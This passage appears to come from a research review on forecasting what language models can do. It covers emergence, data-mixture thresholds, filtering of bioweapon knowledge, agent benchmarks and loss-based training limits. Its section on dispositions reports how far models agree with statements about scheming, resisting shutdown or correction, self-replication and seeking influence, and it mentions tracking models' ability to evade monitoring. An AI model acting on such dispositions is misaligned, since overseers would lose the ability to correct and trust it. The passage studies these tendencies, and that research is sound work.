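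Restarting two layers is only a rough substitute for training from scratch, but the researchers also trained small models from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models could learn to form questions from sentence structure or from a shortcut based on word order. When 10% of the sentences favoured the structural rule, models trained with some random seeds scored near zero on new sentences, while others scored 80% to 100%. Raising that share made models more likely to learn the structural rule, but some still learned the shortcut when all the sentences favoured structure.

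In a separate experiment on adding long numbers, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. A developer who trains only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the probability of success is rising smoothly. A minimum size was still necessary, since no single-layer model learned to add numbers longer than those in its training data.

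### Attention patterns and warning signs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training, using Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds at each size. One task was to complete the second copy of a number sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually learned it, but some smaller ones never did. The onset varied widely between seeds, although larger models learned earlier on average.

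In each run, the probability of the right answer stayed low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. The jump coincided with changes in the attention heads, the parts of the network that set how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Completing the sequence requires a sparse attention pattern, in which the model draws on only a few relevant tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, at least for these simple tasks.

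They also tested whether program-generated sequences could make the onset earlier. They trained models with 160 million parameters on either nested brackets or cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules, and then on 10 billion tokens of web text. Over four seeds, models trained on either kind of sequence tended to learn to repeat earlier phrases sooner, even after counting the extra training. Neither kind consistently helped with continuing numbered lists. Cellular automata helped in one reported run on a task about identifying the right person in a sentence. No model learned the number-copying task within the training budget, with or without the extra sequences.

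Four seeds are too few when the onset varies so much. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a steadier overall benefit at 3 billion parameters. Training first on bracket sequences raised average test scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points in each of three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. So a change in training data can reliably improve average scores while its effect on a particular ability remains uncertain.

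One internal change follows a fairly precise timetable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, which continue earlier patterns. They found that

tokens before onset ≈ 574,000 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context length)^0.38

With a context of 1,024 tokens, the heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens with 16 passages per batch and about 410 million with 512. The formula closely fitted models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.986), and model size made no significant difference. Larger Pythia models did show an earlier onset, perhaps because Baherwani and colleagues measured correct answers, which may also need other parts of the network, while Aoyama and colleagues measured attention patterns.

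The training text affected whether induction heads formed. They need token pairs that recur often within a passage and whose first token reliably predicts the second. When Aoyama and colleagues selected web text so that only 30% of passages contained repeated pairs, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition made the heads develop faster but did not clearly change when they started to form. The formula can predict when they start only if the corpus has enough repetition.

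Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the onset separately for each training run. The warning sign was an attention head that attends to the previous token, which usually forms before induction heads do. In 30 small models trained on an artificial language, this sign typically came 975 steps before the ability, which appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. In all 15 runs reserved for testing, the onset fell within a forecast window of 300 steps. A warning based on training loss came only about 50 steps ahead.

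The rule was also right in nine of ten runs on a second artificial language. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the models had no way to learn the ability. Requiring a second sign, early progress in the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms. A rule that is accurate on one training domain can therefore fail on another, and fixing this rule depended on understanding how the ability develops.

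### Thresholds in the data mixture

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found sudden changes caused by the data mixture. They generated biographies of 320,000 invented people, mixed them with educational web pages, and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of the training tokens, and began to improve steadily above 30%. For models with 410 million parameters, trained with four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero at a 30% share and 80% at 40%.

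Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The jumps also appeared in the loss on biographies, so they didn't come from all-or-nothing scoring.

Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for the model's limited capacity, as in Dai and Zheng's theory of mixtures. Suppose the biographies have a share h of the training tokens, and each fact appears with frequency p within them. A unit of capacity spent on facts then lowers the average loss by about hp. If the reducible loss on web text falls as A/N^α, with N standing for total capacity, a unit spent there lowers the average by (1 − h) × αA/N^(α+1). The model starts to store facts when the first quantity exceeds the second:

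hp > (1 − h) × αA/N^(α+1)

Below this point, web text gets all the capacity. Above it, further capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored them all, because storing them lowers the average loss more than learning more about web text would. At the threshold, both uses lower the average loss equally. In this theory, the average loss therefore stays smooth while the loss on biographies drops steeply, so a general loss curve can't be used to predict the drop.

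When h is small, the minimum share is proportional to 1/(p × N^(α+1)). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283 for model size. In a separate experiment with biographies of different frequencies, they measured 1.152. The two exponents agree fairly well, but the difference matters when extrapolating to much larger models. For a model 100 times larger, the minimum frequency of a fact would fall about 370-fold with the predicted exponent and 200-fold with the measured one.

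The theory also predicts that a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies, because removing some while keeping their total share of the mixture makes each remaining one more frequent. When the researchers kept 56% of a larger set, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to about 40%, but it was near zero when they kept 62.5%.

The same kind of threshold appeared for a simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. Facts and skills in real corpora vary in frequency and difficulty, so their separate thresholds may combine into a smooth overall curve. A rare fact could still go from unlearned to learned over a narrow range. The smooth mixture laws used to predict domain losses would not predict this change, and a trial with a small model could make a useful source of text look worthless.

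### Dates, probabilities and ranges

Developers can forecast the date when an ability will appear only for simple abilities whose internal development is well understood, and so far mainly in small models. Near a threshold, a probability is a more appropriate forecast, but estimating it takes many runs. If five runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). For a large model that will be trained only once, the most realistic forecast is a range of loss or computation in which the ability may appear, reaching perhaps two to four times beyond existing models.

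A new data mixture widens that range considerably. The 90% range for APPS was about 0.06 nats wide, and changing the corpus moved OpenLLaMA's onset on MMLU by 0.09 nats. If new data moved the APPS onset by the same amount, the central forecast would fall from 325 billion parameters to roughly 120 billion, well below the original range. This is only an illustration, since the two results used different tests and measured loss on different text.

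A developer can narrow the range again by training several small models on the new mixture, fine-tuning them on the task and refitting the law. If a small model scores at chance without fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that a larger model will also fail. For rare knowledge, the developer should also estimate how often the relevant facts appear in the corpus, because individual facts can cross the threshold even when the domain's total share stays the same.

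## Forecasting hazardous knowledge, risky dispositions and agent skills

The abilities and tendencies that matter for safety depend on training data in different ways. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens comes mostly from a small body of specialised text, which a developer can remove. The views a model tends to endorse depend partly on how its corpus portrays AI and partly on later training. Agent skills, such as repairing software or breaking into a computer over many steps, depend on the model's general ability, on reinforcement learning and on the tools around the model. A method that forecasts agent skills fairly well can therefore fail completely for hazardous knowledge.

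### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested how much knowledge a developer can remove from a model by filtering its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on an unfiltered corpus and others on versions without text about biological threats. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien reasons that a model that never learned how to make a weapon is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if a user gets it to stop refusing.

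According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the most effective setup used a single-stage filter on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and a multi-stage filter on the 50 billion tokens of the final phase. Scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, fell almost to the level of guessing. The researchers saw no notable loss of unrelated knowledge when they checked general performance with MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

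Training a model of this size on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, with or without the filter. A scaling law in N and D predicts the same loss for both versions, so any forecast of hazardous knowledge from that loss is also the same for both, even though only the model trained without the filter has the knowledge.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic. They used a classifier to find and remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, according to a summary of the paper. This is a drop of only 2.9 points, but a 33% reduction relative to the random baseline, since the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8 if guessing scores 25%.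 Scores on MMLU, code and prose did not drop substantially.

The effect is weaker than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but Anthropic's unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so there was less knowledge to remove. The tests and filters also differed. The two studies are good evidence that a developer can reduce a model's hazardous knowledge without reducing its general ability. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, which might infer the missing knowledge from the remaining text.

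Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report the opposite trend among small models, where filtering became more effective as the models grew. They removed medical knowledge from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters by dropping either whole documents or individual tokens. At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering left the model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was only 30. Dropping tokens also did less damage to other abilities, because a document with some harmful passages usually contains useful ones too.

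These slowdowns can be put in terms of a scaling law. Suppose that loss on the removed subject falls with computation as

L = E + K/C^p

and that filtering makes training s times less efficient on that subject, so that C becomes C/s. If s is the same at every scale, only the coefficient changes, from K to K × s^p. If s grows as C^u, the law becomes

L = E + K/C^(p(1 − u))

and the exponent is smaller. A higher floor would also look like a slowdown that grows with scale. Since the slowdown in Rathi and Radford's experiments did grow, filtering probably changes more than the coefficient. A developer who measured the filter's effect on one small model and assumed a constant slowdown would then underestimate its effect on a large one. Nobody has published such a curve for models near the frontier.

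Filtering the training data controls only what the model memorises. An agent with a search tool can look up some of the missing facts, so a low WMDP-Bio score is a better predictor of low risk for a model working alone than for one with internet access.

### Why the average loss misses the gap

Hazardous text is a tiny part of any broad corpus. Suppose one token in 5,000 of a validation set concerns dangerous biology, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens by one nat. The average loss rises by only 0.0002, a hundredth of the variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between random seeds. Dangerous text would have to make up 2% of the validation set for the filter's effect to match that variation.

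By the same arithmetic, adding a collection of virology papers could greatly improve a model's knowledge of pathogens while the general loss stayed on its forecast curve. In Gu and colleagues' theory, even a sudden jump in the recall of rare facts leaves the average loss smooth.

Even on a fixed set of questions, a model with lower average loss, and so lower perplexity, can be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a transformer of a certain kind predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes a mistake. It also shows that a more confident model has lower perplexity than a less confident one only if it is more accurate by a matching amount.

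Task loss on hazardous questions would reveal the gap, but the developer needs those questions and trial models trained with the planned filter. A curve fitted to earlier, unfiltered models will overestimate what the filtered model knows about hazardous topics. Forecasting is harder for outsiders, who often don't know what a company removed. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weights model. In the same article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI calls the large developers "incredibly secretive" about such work.

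### Agreement with statements about AI risk

Dispositions are harder to define and score than knowledge. Held and colleagues tested the 255 models they had trained on three corpora for their study of relative scaling laws. They used questions that Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had published in 2023, in which a model responds to statements about what it wants or would do. Held and colleagues sorted 28 kinds of statement into five clusters and measured the average probability that a model gave to the risky response.

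Agreement with statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication rose with computation on all three corpora. Agreement with statements about scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to shutdown, correction or oversight) stayed flat or fell. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the risky response changed for each tenfold increase in computation.

| Training corpus | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
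|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline (filtered web text) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web text and rewrites) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

The three rising clusters rose much faster on the two web-heavy corpora than on CommonPile, and agreement with incorrigible statements also fell faster. A forecast fitted to models trained on one corpus would have been wrong about models trained on the others, though the trends mostly went in the same direction.

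These slopes are very small. Over the experiment's hundredfold range of computation, even the steepest one amounts to a change of less than 0.8 percentage points. The largest run used 10^20 operations, about 380,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, so extending the lines that far would be guesswork.

The models were small base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. A base model that gives a high probability to "yes" after a statement about wanting more computing power is predicting how such a text continues. It has no task, no tools and nothing to gain. The results show how pretraining changes the model's predictions about what an AI would endorse. They don't show whether a larger model would try to copy itself or scheme.

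The division between the clusters also depends partly on labelling. A desire to acquire power falls under "influence", unless the power is to be acquired discreetly, which makes it "scheming". The self-improvement cluster includes the fairly harmless wish to be used in the real world, but also a desire to grow more intelligent against the creators' wishes, which could as easily belong under incorrigibility. Held and colleagues conclude that scale makes risks tied to competence more likely, while adversarial risks don't emerge in pretraining. The data fit that conclusion at this scale and with this grouping.

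### Text about AI in the corpus

A language model learns about AI from what people have written about it, and much of that is fiction or warnings about machines that turn against their makers. Some researchers suspect that such text is self-fulfilling, because a model trained to act as an AI assistant may default to the behaviour its training data associates with AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with different amounts of synthetic text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned responses more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned responses from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

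The researchers changed the text deliberately, so this is better evidence about cause than the comparison of three whole corpora, which differ in many ways, but it still comes from test questions. These documents are also a small part of the corpus, so a developer who tracked only the general loss would see little sign that the model's dispositions were changing.

Reinforcement learning then changes the dispositions again. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during this stage. The paper reports that the framework held up in tests on several training pipelines. If it works for large models, developers might forecast a trait from the pressures acting on it, which would be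 more reliable than extrapolating from base models. However, the framework does not cover pretraining, and there is still no formula that predicts a finished model's tendency to deceive from its pretraining mixture.

### Forecasting from other test scores

Researchers have had more success predicting agent skills without using loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published test scores of existing models instead of new training runs. They arranged the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per test. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of columns that account for most of the differences between rows. The first component explained about 80% of the variation. A model's value on that component, called PC-1, is a rough measure of its general capability, and an S-shaped curve converts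 it into a predicted score on another test.

The approach avoids several problems with loss. The models don't need to share a tokenizer or validation text, and their scores already reflect the effects of the data mixture on general ability. It is limited as a forecast because a model has no PC-1 value until someone has built and tested it.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) removed that obstacle by predicting the general score first. Their two-step method uses a straight line and then an S-shaped curve:

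general score = a + b × release date

test score = 1/(1 + exp(−k × (general score − m)))

The general score is either PC-1 or Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The line is fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that beat everything released earlier, and the curve is fitted to all the models. Substituting the line into the curve gives an S-shaped function of release date, which is the same form that a direct fit of score against date would use. Any advantage of the two-step method must therefore come from the extra data in each step.

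They also tried replacing the date with training computation, adjusted for models trained on more tokens than is optimal. For each model, they used Hoffmann and colleagues' law to calculate a loss from N and D, then found the smallest amount of computation that could reach the same loss. This adjusted computation is a forecast of general loss expressed in units of computation, and it treats every training corpus as equivalent.

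To see which method worked best, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The tests covered instruction following, difficult reasoning, mathematics and science. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

| Route to the test score | From adjusted computation | From release date |
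|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predictions from the release date were more accurate on both two-step routes, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as larger budgets. A separate comparison gave each method the true value of its measure, so that only the S-shaped curve could be wrong. On a test left out of PC-1's calculation, the error in predicted scores was 6.8 points for PC-1, 8.0 for Elo and 10.2 for adjusted computation. Scores on other tests thus contain information about a model that N and D don't.

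Some of these test periods lasted only two months, and few models were at the frontier in any of them. The back-tests support forecasts a few months ahead but offer little support for forecasts of a year or more.

### Forecasts for 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three tests of agents by way of Elo ratings, because most frontier models had public Elo ratings but few had scores on every test. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real software bugs. In Cybench, they solve cybersecurity challenges. In RE-Bench, they do AI research engineering, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

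They made separate forecasts for a simple setup, in which the model got a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and for the best published setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs in the simple setup and 62% in the best published one. Both setups used the same underlying model, so differences in pretraining loss could not explain the 29-point gap.

| Test | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | When the score reaches 90%, or 1 on RE-Bench (95% range) |
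|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates are for the best setup on the first two tests and a simple setup on RE-Bench. The range for RE-Bench covers almost eight years, so its central date is close to useless for planning.

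On SWE-bench, the forecast for the best setup was roughly 6 points too high, and the forecast for the simple setup was roughly 20 points too low. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard with a minimal agent that could use only a command line. The gap between the setups was therefore about 7 points, not the 33 that had been forecast. Developers had probably trained the models to do much of what elaborate setups used to do for them.

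Pimpale and colleagues had warned that models trained to reason at length might improve faster than the models behind their curves, nearly all of which were fitted to progress from pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a straight line fitted to the older models would have underestimated later scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

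### Loss and computation at the frontier

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for loss as the main measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). He described the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing one process, training a better predictor of text. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

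He also published the losses of OpenAI's own models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The validation text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the loss measures performance only on code, and removing biology from the training corpus would hardly affect it.

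Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage and objects that the companies' tokenizers differ, so a shared limit in loss per token would be stricter for some companies than for others. Measuring loss in bits per byte would largely fix that. The more serious problem for forecasting is that Pachocki predicts important capabilities at a certain loss without saying what to test for.

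Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection is that loss gives no information about reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. The table shows OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

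| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scores 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly the same loss as each other but score 130, 133 and 140.

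*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. The tokenizer changed between the two models, which may make their losses less comparable. Even so, anyone who forecast agent skills from loss would have expected very little improvement between 2023 and late 2025.

Training computation is no better as a guide. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 in 2024, so those Claude models used at most 2.6 times as much computation, and many used considerably less than 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the figure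 includes reinforcement learning, so uncounted computation from that stage does not explain the low figure. The statement covers only most of the models, and the strongest ones may have used more.

Better algorithms and better data must account for much of the difference. C includes neither, so a threshold for dangerous ability expressed in operations will become outdated as training methods improve. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but it is a much better guide to how much a developer can attempt than to what a particular model can do.

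Kaplan also objects to a limit based on loss because a company could change its training or evaluation to make the measured loss worse while the model stayed just as capable. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

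### What developers forecast and what they test

Developers routinely forecast pretraining loss, and some also forecast scores on ordinary tests, as Meta did for Llama 3. They also track trends in general capability. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the capability scores of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose about 13.6 index points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1 point above the line. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend, so even a forecast of general capability can underestimate the model that matters most.

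Developers usually name dangerous abilities in advance and test for them once a model exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers' safety frameworks specify capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with access to the model and some without, and evaluators compare how many steps they complete. This measures a model's real effect far better than a multiple-choice exam does, but it is slow and can't be done before the model is trained.

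Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three are measurements of finished models. According to the evaluation group METR, the speedup is also becoming harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR tested public models on skills relevant to AI research.

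### How far general progress is a guide

One can reasonably argue that general progress predicts most of what matters. If one component explains 80% of the variation across tests, then a model that is much stronger overall will usually be stronger at hacking and research engineering, whether or not its developer intended this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki goes further, arguing that surprising new abilities arise mainly from better text prediction. On this view, a developer who knows that the next model will be far stronger can expect it to be more dangerous without a separate scaling law for each danger.

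The case for forecasting agent skills is fairly strong. These skills rely on planning, programming and persistence, which also help with many ordinary tasks, so it would be difficult to remove them without harming the rest of the model. A forecast of the best setup's SWE-bench score, made a year ahead, was off by only about 6 points. Reinforcement learning and tools are the main sources of uncertainty, more than the data mixture.

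For hazardous knowledge the case is much weaker, and predicting from other test scores instead of loss doesn't strengthen it. Abilities rise together across existing models partly because most developers train on similar material, a broad crawl of the web with code and science added. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests, so an S-shaped curve fitted to ordinary models would have predicted about the same WMDP-Bio score for both and been badly wrong about the filtered ones. Developers therefore can't rely on a correlation between two abilities to predict what will happen after they deliberately remove the source of one.

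Dispositions fit the general trend worst. In Held and colleagues' small models, some kinds of agreement rose with computation while others fell. Tice and colleagues changed the rate of misaligned responses fivefold by altering the training text about AI.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of the Celsius scale. Progress that forms a straight line in Elo forms an S-shaped curve in test scores. Neither shows how much closer a model has come to being dangerous, so even an accurate forecast of the index may not predict this.

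General forecasts are most useful for deciding when to start testing. If the next model is expected to score well above a model that already came close to a dangerous threshold, the developer has reason to prepare the hard tests before training ends. A low forecast is a poor reason to skip them, since changing the setup alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench by 29 points. A developer relying on a data filter needs to train small models of several sizes with that filter and test them on the knowledge it should have removed.
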